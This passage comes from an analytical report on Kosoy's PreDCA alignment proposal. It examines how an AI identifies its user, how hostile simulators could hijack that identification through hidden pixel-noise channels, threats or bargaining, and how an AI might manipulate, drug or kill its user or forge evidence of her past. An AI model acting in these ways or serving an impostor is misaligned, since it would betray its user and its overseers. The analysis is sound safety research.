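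Even with that repair, the procedure only identifies which programs affect which others, while the user is supposed to be the agent in the *tightest* loop. One could measure tightness by counting the computations each person might run depending on what the AI displays. When the AI displays 8 bits, the person at the screen may run any of 256 different computations, one for each message, while the neighbour runs one of two. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers are 8 and 1, the same as the mutual information figures. One could measure the loop's length by following the chain from the AI's code to the user's program and back to the AI's code with a longer history. This is only a suggestion of how the two definitions might fit together. Kosoy's 2023 account describes the loop as short and tight but gives no formula for either property.

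### A user of the AI's own making

If closeness were the only criterion, the AI could easily cheat. It could write a small agent, run it on its own hardware and exchange messages with it every microsecond, forming a closer loop than any human could. The AI could also give this agent a trivial goal, such as keeping a certain number in memory at zero, and then satisfy it perfectly.

Kosoy replies that the user must still pass the precursor test, which excludes any agent whose existence depends on what the AI does. The 2023 version adds another safeguard by learning only from the user's past before the AI first influenced them, since an agent built by the AI has no such past.

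This leaves agents that existed beforehand and that the AI merely brings closer. Suppose a simple trading program has been running for years on another company's server and is a precursor because it could have prevented the AI by bankrupting the laboratory. If the AI connects itself to that server, the program may soon be in a faster loop with it than any person is. Kosoy doesn't discuss this case. Her method offers some protection because it tests the loop with random actions, which are very unlikely to set up a network connection. But if the AI has already made the connection by the time of the test, random messages will travel over it as easily as deliberate ones. Testing only the earliest part of the AI's history would help, and the 2023 version relies on that part.

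### Who else is in the room

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with its user. The user can read everything the AI puts on a terminal, and the AI watches her through a camera. No other agent has a loop this short and tight with the AI during this early period.

That is true only if nobody else is there. Kosoy warns in a note that the designers must set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure the room contains no other agents, or they risk the AI version of *The Fly*. In that film, a scientist teleports himself without noticing a fly in the machine, and the machine merges the two.

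The threshold behind the joke is a real difficulty. PreDCA counts something as an agent if it scores high enough on a measure of agency, which in the 2023 version is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). If the threshold is too low, a fly might pass, and it is in a causal loop with the AI because it sees the screen flicker and the camera records its movement. If the threshold is too high, the human might fail, leaving the AI with no user. Humans presumably score far above flies, so a wide range of thresholds would work. But nobody has computed either score, and the designers need to know roughly where that range lies to choose a threshold within it.

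Software may be a harder case than insects. Developers often use automated monitors to check an AI's output and intervene if something looks wrong. A monitor sophisticated enough to count as an agent would read each message within milliseconds, and its verdicts would go straight back to the AI. If it could also have blocked the launch, it would be a precursor. A rule that picks the fastest loop would then identify the monitor as the user instead of the person at the screen. The original protocol could have labelled the monitor "irrelevant" because it was an earlier AI, but the 2023 version no longer sorts agents in this way. (Kosoy doesn't consider monitors; the case is an inference from her definitions.) Designers who followed her advice about the room would have to keep out agent-like software as well as people, which would mean giving up some ordinary safety precautions.

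### Exactly one user, or none

Another weakness of choosing the highest-scoring agent is that an intruder whose loop was only slightly tighter than the user's would replace her. Soto worried that a simulator could arrange such an advantage. Kosoy replied in November 2022 by describing a different rule, under which every agent whose loop is within a set threshold counts as a user. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one.

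With the three people in the table, the result depends on where the threshold lies:

| Loop must close within | Minimum information each way | Who counts as a user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4 bits | the person at the screen | keep the hypothesis |
| 10 seconds | 1 bit | the person at the screen and the neighbour | discard it |
| 5 seconds | 4 bits | nobody | discard it |

An intruder can no longer replace the user by being slightly closer to the AI, since both would be within the threshold and the hypothesis would be discarded. Small delays by the user also don't matter, such as taking nine seconds to respond instead of eight.

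But the AI applies the rule to the true hypothesis too. Suppose the engineer switches on the AI while a colleague looks over her shoulder. Both see every symbol within a second, and the camera records both equally well, so any threshold that admits one admits the other. The true hypothesis therefore contains two users, and the AI discards it. This follows from the rule as Kosoy stated it, though she doesn't give the example.

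The AI's behavior then depends on which hypotheses are left. Suppose the true hypothesis had 97% of the weight, other hypotheses with two users had 2%, and the last 1% belonged to a hypothesis on which the colleague is a lifelike puppet and not an agent. Only the puppet hypothesis has exactly one user, so it now determines everything the AI does. The AI would serve the engineer while planning for a world in which her colleague is an object. Further evidence wouldn't bring the true hypothesis back, because the AI dropped it for having the wrong number of users and not for making bad predictions. Evidence might eventually count against the puppet hypothesis, but the AI would then just act on another of the remaining hypotheses. If none remained, the AI would have nothing to maximize, and the specification doesn't say what it should do then.

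The older rule handles this case better. It would pick one of the two people, perhaps for a trivial reason such as who sat nearer to the camera, but the AI would keep its true beliefs about the world. So the discard rule protects better against an adversary but worse against carelessness. That may be a reasonable trade if hostile hypotheses are the main danger and the designers can control who is near the AI. A project about to switch on a superintelligence could reasonably be expected to leave one person alone with the machine during its early history, but this would be a great deal to ask of anything like today's commercial AI systems, which talk to enormous numbers of people at once.

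Even if the engineer were alone in the room, the AI might still count more than one user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers the objection that a human being may really be several agents. Kosoy replies that the theory might need extending to cover this, or that the agents might cooperate so well that they behave as one. The second possibility could be all PreDCA needs to infer the user's values, but to count users correctly, the agent detector would also have to identify them as a single agent. If it detected two, the AI would count the engineer as two users and discard every hypothesis that described her correctly.

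### One person or a group

Many people help build an AI, and more than one might reasonably expect it to serve them. The original version of PreDCA partly allowed for this by combining the values of all the human precursors. In 2023, Kosoy made what she called a simplifying assumption that there is a single user, and left the generalization to groups "as an exercise to the reader".

In a note, she speculates that the exercise may be unnecessary because the AI might arrange superrational cooperation among everyone who could affect the creation of this AI or a similar one. Superrational agents cooperate because each expects the others, who reason in the same way, to make the same choice. An engineer who could have become the user might have helped build the AI on the understanding that whoever became the user would look after the engineer's interests too. If the actual user's values and reasoning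 would lead her to honour that understanding, an AI acting on her behalf would do so too.

This requires a lot of the user, who would have to be the sort of agent that keeps a bargain nobody made explicitly. The AI would also have to infer this from her program. Even then, the cooperation would come too late to help the two people at the screen, because it begins only once the AI has a user to act for, and by then the AI has discarded the hypothesis that contains them both. The optional bargaining step in the 2023 specification has the same limit, because it takes place between the users of *different* hypotheses, and each hypothesis has exactly one user.

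A direct generalization would accept every agent within the threshold and combine their values. This would include the values of the engineer and her colleague, but also those of the monitor, the fly if it passed as an agent, and any hostile agent that got within the threshold, which is the problem the discard rule was meant to prevent. A rule for groups would need some way to tell a second user from an intruder, and Kosoy had given up the classifier meant to do that.

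## Simulated users and hostile simulators

A hostile simulator such as Mu is the agent that PreDCA most needs to avoid identifying as the user. Under the hypothesis that Mu is running a simulation, Mu easily passes the precursor test, but it also needs a short, tight causal loop with the AI to count as the user.

In November 2022, Soto described how a simulator might get one. It could see the AI's outputs sooner than the simulated human does, perhaps by slowing the simulation down. It could respond through microscopic changes to the simulated world that depend on the simulator's moment-to-moment behaviour and affect what the AI perceives.

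Invented numbers show how large the advantage could be. PreDCA measures the loop along the AI's own timeline. If Mu's computer takes an hour to simulate one second, and Mu spends 3.6 seconds reading a message and responding, only a thousandth of a second passes for the AI, compared with eight seconds for the person at the screen in the earlier example. Mu could send its response by setting the last binary digit of every pixel in the AI's camera, which in a real camera is mostly noise. A million pixels would carry up to a million bits per image, while the AI learned only 5 bits about the person at the screen. The AI would have trouble telling these digits from ordinary noise, so its observations wouldn't count against the hypothesis.

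Kosoy had already conceded that a malign hypothesis might be "cleverly arranged" to make a malign agent the user, but at the time PreDCA included a classifier to catch this. The classifier was later removed, so Soto's case needed another answer.

### The exchange between Soto and Kosoy

Kosoy first replied with the threshold rule. Mu and the engineer would both count as users, so the AI would discard the hypothesis.

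Soto asked whether the simulator could put itself inside the threshold and push the human outside it. The simulator would then be the only user, and the AI would keep the hypothesis.

Kosoy replied that the simulation has to match what we take to be reality, or the AI's observations will falsify it. Mu therefore has to compute everything the AI can see, including how the user and the AI respond to each other. They have to interact as closely in the simulation as they do in reality.

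This is a good argument about what the AI actually observes, but the test for closeness relies on random messages, most of which the AI never sends. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy agreed that no observation can falsify a prediction about a course of action the AI never takes. A hypothesis could therefore match every actual exchange and still imply that the engineer would have ignored all the messages the AI didn't send. What counts against such a hypothesis is its length. A simulation that runs something like the engineer gets her unseen responses right at no extra cost, while switching her off for unsent messages takes an additional clause. Nobody has estimated how many bits that clause would need. (Neither Soto nor Kosoy raised this point.)

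Soto next objected that the AI is never certain of every detail of its surroundings. A simulator could make tiny changes to details the AI is still unsure about, such as parts of the user's brain, which would slow information passing between her and the AI.

Kosoy replied that if the information takes only a little longer, the user will still be inside the threshold. If the limit is ten seconds and an engineer closes the loop in eight, Mu would have to add more than two seconds to exclude the engineer, and the camera would show the delay. The reply works only if the designers leave such a margin, because with a limit of 8.1 seconds, a delay of a fifth of a second would exclude the engineer. But a longer limit lets in more bystanders, and then the AI may discard the true hypothesis for having too many users.

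Kosoy then raised a greater concern, that the simulation might contain only a coarse-grained user, a low-detail version of the human that doesn't register as an agent. Soto accepted that the threshold fails only if a user with this little detail is enough for the simulator's purposes.

### When the simulated human is too crude to count

Mu needs to know which keys the engineer presses and how she looks on camera, and it may not have to simulate every nerve cell in her head to find out. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows for knowing something about a computation without running it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of a straight man who hates getting wet. Someone can work out that he wouldn't enjoy a man's kiss in a thunderstorm, but knowing exactly how he would dislike it requires running the full computation of his brain. Similarly, a simulation that settles the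 engineer's keystrokes but leaves her nerve signals open may run only a simpler program that produces keystrokes, instead of her own program. That simpler program may score too low on the agency measure to count as an agent.

The threshold rule then gives four possible results, which follow from Kosoy's statement of it:

| The simulated engineer | Mu's loop with the AI | Users | What the AI does |
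|---|---|---|---|
| registers as an agent | outside the threshold | the engineer | keeps the hypothesis and serves her |
| registers as an agent | inside the threshold | the engineer and Mu | discards the hypothesis |
| doesn't register | outside the threshold | none | discards the hypothesis |
| doesn't register | inside the threshold | Mu | keeps the hypothesis and serves Mu |

In the last row, Mu becomes the user without slowing the human's loop. The rule against multiple users doesn't prevent this, because PreDCA identifies only one user.

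Kosoy suggested two possible answers. The designers could define a "coarse grained agent" and let such agents be candidate users. The engineer would then count again in the last row, so the AI would find two users and discard the hypothesis. Alternatively, anything able to pass for a person at low resolution may have to be a real agent with similar goals, in which case the definition needs no change. She thought settling the matter would take more mathematics. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that a crude simulation may be impossible, since it has to be good enough that the AI can't distinguish it from reality.

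Loosening the detector could make it accept new impostors, though Kosoy doesn't discuss this. Suppose the engineer has an email program that drafts replies in her style. The program is older than the AI and could have prevented the AI from existing by drafting a disastrous message to the laboratory's funders. If the program runs on the same terminal, a detector built to accept rough versions of people might count it as a second user, and the AI would discard the true hypothesis. The AI's internal model of the engineer is less of a problem because it exists only if the AI builds it, so it fails the precursor test.

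A distorted simulation of the engineer would be worse. PreDCA infers values from a person's whole policy, including her responses to situations that never arise, but a simulation has to match only the behaviour that the AI can see. Mu could design a simulated engineer who types exactly what the real one types in every exchange, but whose program would give Mu control of the world if anyone asked. The looser detector, which accepts coarse-grained agents, might accept her as the only user, and the AI would then infer Mu's goals from her. The extra instructions make the hypothesis longer, which counts against it by an unknown amount. If Kosoy's second suggestion is right, this simulation is impossible, because a convincing imitation must have similar goals. But then the designers may not need the looser detector, which seems safe only if something close to that suggestion is true.

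Soto also repeated the broader worry about weeding bad candidates out of an enormous search. Kosoy replied that some cryptographic protocols are immune to every attack, given the assumptions of the model and some widely believed conjectures about which computations are hard, so nobody has to list the attacks. Soto accepted this. PreDCA still needs different assumptions, because cryptographers usually limit the attacker's computing power, and a simulator in a hypothetical universe may have any amount. Kosoy's assumptions are about the AI and its user.

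### The right user in the wrong world

The first row of the table is dangerous even though the AI has identified the engineer and wants what she wants. The AI also believes it is living in Mu's simulation, so Mu controls what it expects to happen next. Kosoy told Filan that the simulators can make something wonderful happen if the AI replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible happen if it doesn't. An AI devoted to the engineer would replace itself for her sake, but in the real world nothing wonderful would follow, and the AI that could have noticed the mistake would no longer exist.

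An aligned AI therefore needs suitable beliefs as well as the right values. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls its test of success Criterion A. With U for the user's utility function and B for her beliefs, an aligned AI chooses its policy π so as to maximize, at least approximately,

E_B[ U | π ],

the expected value of U under π, as judged by B. Kosoy calls getting U right axiological alignment, which is more or less what other researchers call outer alignment. Getting B right is epistemic alignment. She argues that it implies inner alignment, the absence of hostile agents among the models that an AI learns. An AI whose starting beliefs are too far from the user's may settle on a hypothesis that the user would have rejected, and that hypothesis may contain a hostile agent.

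B stands for the user's beliefs before the AI adds its own evidence. Criterion A doesn't require the AI's conclusions to be true. Suppose the engineer, reasoning in her own way from the AI's evidence, would conclude that Mu runs the world. An AI that reaches the same conclusion and gives Mu what it wants has satisfied Criterion A, even if there is no simulation and she loses everything. PreDCA therefore only has to keep the AI from accepting a simulation hypothesis that its user would reject.

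### The agreement conjecture

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she saw the acausal attack as a failure of this kind of agreement. The AI sees the same evidence as its user from a different vantage point, and concludes that it is in a simulation, which the user shouldn't conclude. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to Cartesian agents, because each one's starting beliefs are about its own observations, so in effect no two start from the same beliefs.

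She conjectured that agents using infra-Bayesian physicalism would agree. Her 2022 version gives these conditions for two agents:

1. They inhabit the same physical universe.
2. They have a tight enough causal relationship that each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
4. They start from similar or compatible beliefs.
5. They have similar utility functions. (Kosoy marked this one as possibly unnecessary.)

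Under these conditions the two should arrive at compatible beliefs, even if translating between their viewpoints is complicated. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* restates this as the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, according to which two agents will converge to similar posteriors if they use infra-Bayesian physicalism, live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. (A prior is what an agent believes before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is what it believes afterwards.) This version replaces the third condition with the requirement that both agents use infra-Bayesian physicalism, and it drops the fifth.

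The article supports the conjecture with a story in which Alice has much more influence on the world than Bob. If both are Cartesian, Alice finds simulation hypotheses more believable than Bob does, because simulators have more to gain by deceiving her. Elsewhere Kosoy makes the same point by comparing a holy figure with a milkmaid and asking why attackers would bother with the milkmaid. Even if Alice and Bob both come to believe in simulators, they will often believe in different ones, each with a reason to simulate that person's experience.

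The lengths of the hypotheses explain how this happens. Suppose the laws of the real universe take 500 bits to describe and those of the simulators' universe take 520. A Cartesian agent must also add bridge rules to locate its own observations.

| Who is judging | Real universe | Simulators' universe | Which is favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian Alice | 500 + 200 = 700 bits | 520 + 30 = 550 bits | simulation, by 150 bits |
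| Cartesian Bob | 500 + 200 = 700 bits | 520 + 250 = 770 bits | reality, by 70 bits |
| Alice or Bob, using physicalism | 500 bits | 520 bits | reality, by 20 bits |

The simulators have made Alice's observations easy to find in their universe, so her bridge rules are short there. Bob's are longer, because his observations have to be picked out from the details of a simulation made for Alice. Without bridge rules, Alice and Bob compare the same two numbers, and both favour reality over the simulation by about a million to one.

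Equal lengths aren't quite enough, because Bob can ignore the simulation hypothesis if his program doesn't run in the simulators' universe. In that case, he wouldn't exist if the hypothesis were true. Kosoy argues that Bob's program does run there, because Alice watches him closely and anyone who simulates what she sees has to simulate him too. In this theory, having an experience means that the right computation is running, so Bob should expect to find himself in the simulation made for Alice and give the hypothesis about as much credence as she does.

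For PreDCA, Alice is the AI and Bob is the user. If the conjecture is true, every hypothesis the AI settles on will contain the user in a causal loop that identifies them as the user. Any hostile hypothesis that remains will have to be one the user should also believe. Kosoy hopes for a theorem that excludes undesirable hypotheses completely, but leaves finding its exact assumptions and ensuring that they hold to future work.

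The coarse-grained user is a problem here too. If the simulators can satisfy Alice, the AI, with a version of Bob, the user, that is too crude to run Bob's program, then Bob has no experiences in their universe. He therefore has no reason to take the simulation seriously, even though Alice may believe in it.

Alice and Bob could also agree and both be wrong. If the simulators' universe took 480 bits instead of 520, they would both favour the simulation by a million to one. If they were mistaken, that would be a disaster for them, but not a failure of alignment by Criterion A.

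### Is the user that kind of agent?

The conjecture covers two agents that both use infra-Bayesian physicalism. The designers can build the AI that way, but they can't choose how a human being reasons. Kosoy leaves open whether people are physicalist agents. She observes that they were slow to accept that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe, resisted the theory of evolution, and are still confused about free will and quantum physics. A physicalist agent shouldn't have these difficulties. Yet she also notes that people did eventually work out laws of physics that favour no one's viewpoint. She has speculated that a Cartesian agent could do this, less efficiently, by containing a smaller physicalist reasoner, and that the inefficiency might explain why science took so long to develop. But this wouldn't make the conjecture apply to humans. She warned that such reasoners inside two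 different agents might have different goals, which could cause serious misalignment.

If humans are Cartesian, Kosoy's fallback is what she calls a transcartesian agent, an AI that treats its own position in the universe as ordinary and its user's as special. Each of its hypotheses includes a map from the state of the physical world to the user's history of actions and observations, and the actions must be ones the user's program would output. The complexity of bridge rules again counts against a hypothesis, but the rules are the user's rather than the AI's. The AI may therefore come to believe a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would dismiss. Kosoy doesn't count this as an alignment problem, because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling.

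This answer is consistent with Criterion A, but it gives simulators a reason to change targets. In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob is safe because nobody gains by deceiving him. Once a superintelligent AI acts on whatever is convincing from Bob's point of view, he becomes one of the most valuable targets in the world. (This is an inference from the proposal. Kosoy described the transcartesian idea as being at a very early stage.)

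One reader asked Kosoy whether she would believe the attackers' story if she studied the matter long enough. The reader argued that if she would, then on reflection she is on the attackers' side, and if she wouldn't, an AI with humanlike priors presumably wouldn't either. Kosoy replied that the attack depends on one's point of view, so the AI and its user could both be vulnerable without ending up with the same beliefs. She suspected that physicalist agents would agree, but said she hadn't proved it.

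### How similar the priors must be

Even if the engineer reasons as a physicalist, her prior won't exactly match the one the designers gave the AI. Kosoy expects the two priors to differ the way two programming languages do. A hypothesis that is short in one may be longer in the other, but by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. Kosoy hopes this translation is simple.

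Suppose it takes 15 bits in each direction. The length of any one hypothesis can then differ by up to 15 bits between the two languages, and a comparison of two hypotheses can shift by up to 30 bits. In the example above, the reality hypothesis was ahead by 20 bits, so a shift of 30 would put it 10 bits behind, and the AI would believe in the simulation while its user didn't.

Differences in the prior normally matter less as an agent gathers evidence. Kosoy says the prior doesn't matter in a learnable setting, where an agent can recover from its early mistakes. She grants that the real world has traps, meaning actions that nobody can undo, so the difference does matter there, though "perhaps not critically".

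This reply is especially weak against an acausal attack, because the attacker plans for the AI to fall into a trap before evidence can correct a bad prior. Kosoy also suggests that PreDCA make more use of the prior it infers from the user. That would address the problem directly if the AI can infer a person's prior to within a few bits.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Kosoy had a different worry about the fifth condition on the 2022 list, similar utility functions. The AI gets its utility function from whichever agent it takes to be the user. If it has already found the right person, the two share a utility function and the theorem applies, but the theorem only guarantees that the AI finds the right person. If it has found Mu instead, the utility functions differ and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kosoy said this might make the whole argument "a useless tautology".

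Kosoy also saw a possible way out of the circle between the AI and its user, by loose analogy with a result about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, which seems circular, but a theorem of logic due to Martin Löb implies that they do cooperate. She didn't say how a similar argument would work for the AI and its user.

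The 2023 statement avoids the problem by leaving out the condition, but a note to the conjecture makes the condition hard to drop. Kosoy writes that infra-Bayesian physicalism has no real rule for updating beliefs, so an agent has no well-defined posterior in general. The conjecture is about posteriors only in a "behaviorist" sense, and an agent's behavior depends on what it wants.

In an example invented for this report, a farmer and a picnicker have the same evidence, and both hold a hypothesis that leaves tomorrow's weather completely open. Since each plans for the worst case, the farmer prepares for drought and the picnicker packs an umbrella. Their behaviour suggests that the farmer expects sun and the picnicker expects rain, although they hold the same hypothesis. It therefore seems necessary either to put some condition on utility functions or to define agreement in a way that doesn't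 depend on behaviour.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof, refutation or sharper statement of the conjecture. Kosoy has added notes to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* saying that a separate conjecture, about inferring utility functions, is false as stated, and that the monotonicity problem now has a seemingly satisfactory solution, but she added no note to the agreement conjecture. Her later review of progress on the agenda lists no agreement theorem. A proof would first need exact definitions of "similar" priors, "most" of the evidence, and convergence in a theory without posteriors.

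A blunter defence would be to give the AI a prior that excludes simulation hypotheses, which Kosoy calls an "atheist prior" in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*. She connects it with a hypothetical field she calls metacosmology, which would study what kinds of universe produce intelligent life, what the minds in them want and what resources they have. It would indicate which simulators are likely, and how far simulators can influence an AI depends on how much the AI knows about the subject. Designers might use the same knowledge to build the atheist prior, but Kosoy thinks this could be very difficult in practice. Soto pointed out that designers would also face the problem of ontology identification, because they would have to specify what counts as a simulation.

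### Bargaining with users who may not exist

If the AI can't exclude every hypothesis with the wrong user, it matters how much influence those users get. In the simplest version of the 2023 specification, a user's influence depends on the weight of the hypotheses in which they are the user. If Mu is the user in hypotheses with a millionth of the total weight, its wishes count for about a millionth of what the AI maximizes, provided the AI measures everyone's utility on a comparable scale.

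Kosoy thought this was probably not the best method, because it does not allow acausal trade, in which agents with no physical contact benefit each other by reasoning about what the other would do. She gave Filan the example of an agent who likes apples but lives in a universe better suited to bananas, and a second agent with the opposite problem. Both gain if each grows the other's favourite fruit. The optional bargaining step allows such trades. It uses Nash bargaining, with the policy from the simpler method as the disagreement point.

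Nash bargaining selects the policy that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁(π) − d₁) × (u₂(π) − d₂) × …

Here uᵢ(π) is what user i expects from policy π, and dᵢ is what they expect from the disagreement point. Policies that leave anyone below dᵢ are not allowed. For an invented case with two users, the engineer and Mu, suppose there are three possible deals:

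| Deal | Engineer's gain | Mu's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 20 | not allowed |

The AI chooses deal B. The engineer has some protection, since Mu can't impose deal C however much it would gain from it. Judged by her own beliefs, the engineer never ends up worse off than she would have been without bargaining.

But Mu's influence no longer depends on how plausible Mu is. If we divide Mu's gains by a million, to reflect the tiny weight of its hypothesis, the products for A and B become 4 and 6 millionths, and the AI still chooses B. Nash's rule ignores the scale on which each party measures its utility, so any discount of this kind cancels out. Adding up the gains weighted by plausibility would have favoured A. There could also be a great many implausible users, each with the same bargaining power as the engineer. A standard remedy is to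 raise each party's gain to a power that reflects its weight, so that an unlikely user has little effect on the product. Kosoy's brief outline doesn't say whether she intends this. (The calculation and the objection are inferences from the outline.)

The engineer's concessions depend on who the other user is. A faithful simulated copy of her has the same values and the same prior, so she has nothing to concede. A distorted copy, with goals that Mu chose, bargains on Mu's behalf. It can gain only through deals that are also improvements for the engineer under her inferred prior, but there may be many of these if that prior assigns significant probability to simulations. For example, Mu could offer her a paradise in its own universe in exchange for control of ours, and an AI that trusted the inferred prior would judge this a good deal for her.

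Mu could also use threats. It can't change which policy is the disagreement point, but it controls that policy's consequences within its simulation. If it commits to tormenting the simulated engineer unless the AI gives way, d₁ falls by an amount that depends on the probability her prior gives the simulation, and giving way starts to look like a gain. Kosoy recognizes the general danger and writes that people who study metacosmology would need to commit in advance not to accept blackmail from potential simulators. Her outline of the bargaining step includes no such commitment, and adding one would require a definition that distinguishes threats from offers.

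## Tampering with the user or with evidence of the user's past

An AI that has correctly identified the engineer as its user can still go wrong by changing her. If its goal is to satisfy whatever she wants, and she wants something difficult, it could persuade, drug or operate on her until she wants something easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put a version of this objection to Kosoy in 2022. He argued that nothing an AI can sense settles what humans want, because the AI can fool or take apart the people who rate its actions.

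Kosoy replied that the universe was already running certain programs before anyone turned the AI on, and that some of them were agents with approximately well-defined utility functions. Taking a person apart later doesn't change which programs ran earlier. PreDCA serves the goals the user had before the AI first influenced her, and the AI uses the theory's notion of causation to identify when that influence began. As Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this leaves the AI no "perverse incentive" to modify her.

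Suppose the engineer wants a cure for a disease. The AI can work on the cure, or it can make her want only a tidy desk and then tidy it.

| What the AI does | Score by the values she ends up with | Score by her values before the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the cure | 60 | 60 |
| Changes her and tidies the desk | 100 | 0 |

An AI that uses the first column changes her, while one that uses the second works on the cure. Killing her doesn't help the second AI either, because her earlier values are still the standard for judging outcomes.

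The cut-off removes one reason to change or kill the user, but it doesn't forbid either. The AI would still teach her Spanish if she had wanted to learn it. It would avoid killing her because she values her life. If it failed to infer this, or concluded that she would gladly die for the cure, the cut-off wouldn't protect her.

### A program instead of a record of past acts

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could use data gathered while AI is still weak and has few options to learn what people want a powerful AI to do. A record of the engineer's life may show that she returned three lost wallets, but not how she would want someone to use a technology that could end ageing.

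Kosoy answered that a program gives an AI much more information to use in new situations than particular acts do. For example, the engineer's program has an output for a shipwreck even if she never goes to sea.

The AI still has to find the right program, and Kosoy notes that it needs a way to choose between equivalent ones, probably by description complexity. On one reading, equivalent programs are those that give the same responses in every situation the engineer has met so far. One program might compute her responses from the workings of her brain, while another does the same but adds a clause that makes her steal the lifeboat. The clause makes the second program longer and nothing in her past supports it, so the AI prefers the first.

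Inferring values from a whole program also changes what counts as tampering, though Kosoy doesn't spell this out. A persuasive speech is an input to the engineer's program, and her response to it is part of her policy whether or not the AI gives the speech. Giving it therefore doesn't change the values the AI should infer. Brain surgery might replace her program with a different one, which the cut-off excludes.

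But the user's policy also includes what she would do after someone deceived or brainwashed her, and the cut-off doesn't remove those responses. The AI's method for inferring values from a program has to identify those responses as results of manipulation.

### Erased and forged evidence

A reader of Soto's 2022 summary of PreDCA pointed out that the AI can't observe the past. It has to infer what the user did from traces that exist now, such as a photograph or the furniture she bought. Someone could erase those traces or plant false ones.

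Soto expected a sufficiently capable AI to work out what had happened, because physical events are so interconnected that burning or forging a diary leaves traces. The reader agreed that there would be traces but asked whether there would be enough, and whether anyone could bound the loss of information. Blowing up a lot of things at once might destroy more information than the AI could recover elsewhere.

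Another commenter was more optimistic, because the AI needs only a good understanding of a person's preferences, not a perfect copy of her life. Someone with a large digital footprint might leave enough data for that.

Soto replied, without offering a bound, that the AI reconstructs the whole past and then looks at what the user did in it, instead of searching for traces of one person. An AI that couldn't do this with moderate accuracy would probably also understand the present world poorly, so people could easily turn it off. He thought an AI's abilities were much less likely to fail in a way that changed its goal but left it otherwise competent.

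This argument is reasonable for an AI that is weak in general. It is less convincing if the AI understands physics, factories and people very well but a fire has destroyed most of the evidence about one woman's past. A more intelligent AI can make better use of the surviving evidence, but it can't recover information that is no longer within reach. Soto partly allowed for this, writing that PreDCA might be slightly more dangerous for extremely capable systems if efficiently reconstructing the past is physically impossible.

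A bound could be stated in statistical terms. Suppose two accounts of what the engineer valued are equally likely, and the probability distributions of the traces they would leave overlap by 0.4. Even a perfect reasoner choosing between the accounts will then be wrong 20% of the time, half the overlap. Destroying evidence increases the overlap. A useful guarantee would limit the overlap between any two accounts that call for very different actions, but nobody in the exchange attempted one.

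The engineer herself is probably the best evidence of her past, because a second after the AI starts, her brain is almost the same as it was a second before. This gives the AI a reason to leave her unharmed, but only until it has learned enough about her.

### Who gains from false evidence

The AI itself gains nothing by forging evidence if its goal depends on what the engineer really valued. Suppose it thinks she was equally likely to have wanted a city or a forest on a piece of land. Building a city is worth 12 if she wanted a city, planting a forest is worth 10 if she wanted a forest, and giving her the wrong one is worth 0. Her diary, which the AI hasn't read, records which one she wanted.

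If the AI reads the diary and does what she wanted, it can expect (12 + 10) / 2 = 11. If it replaces the diary with a forgery that praises cities and then builds a city, it can expect (12 + 0) / 2 = 6. It would expect the same 6 from building a city without touching the diary, so it gains nothing by forging the diary, and it would gain nothing by burning it either.

That depends on how the AI evaluates its plans. PreDCA's specification scores a plan by the values that the user really has under each hypothesis. A careless approximation might instead judge plans by whatever the AI will believe about her values afterwards. The AI would then score the forgery at 12, because it would end up convinced that she wanted a city, and 12 is better than 11. This would bring back the wireheading problem that PreDCA is meant to avoid, with the diary as the reward channel. (The example and this warning are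 inferences from the specification.)

Other people can gain from a forgery even if the AI follows the specification exactly. A property developer who wants the city has a motive to plant a false diary. The AI would consider that the diary might be forged, but a good enough forgery could still mislead it. It could also misread genuine evidence. In both cases the AI would be trying to serve the engineer's real values but would be wrong about what they were. Fixing its goal to the past doesn't prevent these mistakes, so PreDCA has to rely on the AI being good at reconstructing the past.

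### Users whom earlier AI systems have shaped

By the time anyone builds an AI like this, its user may have spent years talking to earlier AI systems, and the developers may have trained her, paid her and argued with her. Neither Kosoy nor Soto discusses where the cut-off should fall in that case.

Taken literally, the definition sets the cut-off at the first influence of this particular AI, which could be well before launch. If the engineer spent six months reading the outputs of the AI's code in tests, the code was already affecting what she saw. A sensible rule would probably place the cut-off before those tests, but it would have to treat the program in the tests and the finished AI as the same agent.

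An earlier AI with different code is a different program, so the cut-off doesn't exclude its influence. If a chatbot had spent five years making the engineer more trusting of AI, PreDCA would treat her trust as part of who she was. The 2022 classifier would have labelled the chatbot "irrelevant", which keeps the AI from serving the chatbot's goals but doesn't correct for the chatbot's effect on her.

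The new AI can't exploit this, since it didn't exist when the earlier AI was operating. But the earlier AI could, if it expected its successor to serve whatever the engineer valued at launch. A company that wanted a powerful AI to favour its interests could also do so, by influencing the engineer's opinions before launch or by choosing a user who already agreed with the company.

Moving the cut-off back, say to ten years before launch, would exclude the chatbot's influence, but also everything the engineer had learned in those years from raising a child or changing careers. Parents, teachers and advertisers shape people's values too, and no date separates their legitimate influence from manipulation. PreDCA would need a way to tell which influences corrupt a person's values, but its definition of causation only identifies which influences came from the AI.

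### Whether the cut-off fixes today's values in place

The cut-off protects the user's values from the AI by making the AI serve the values she held at one time. Soto worried that those values, with all their quirks, would then shape the whole future. One of his conditions for PreDCA to work is that either maximizing what present people want leaves room for later moral development, or the resulting lock-in is one we would consider ethically successful.

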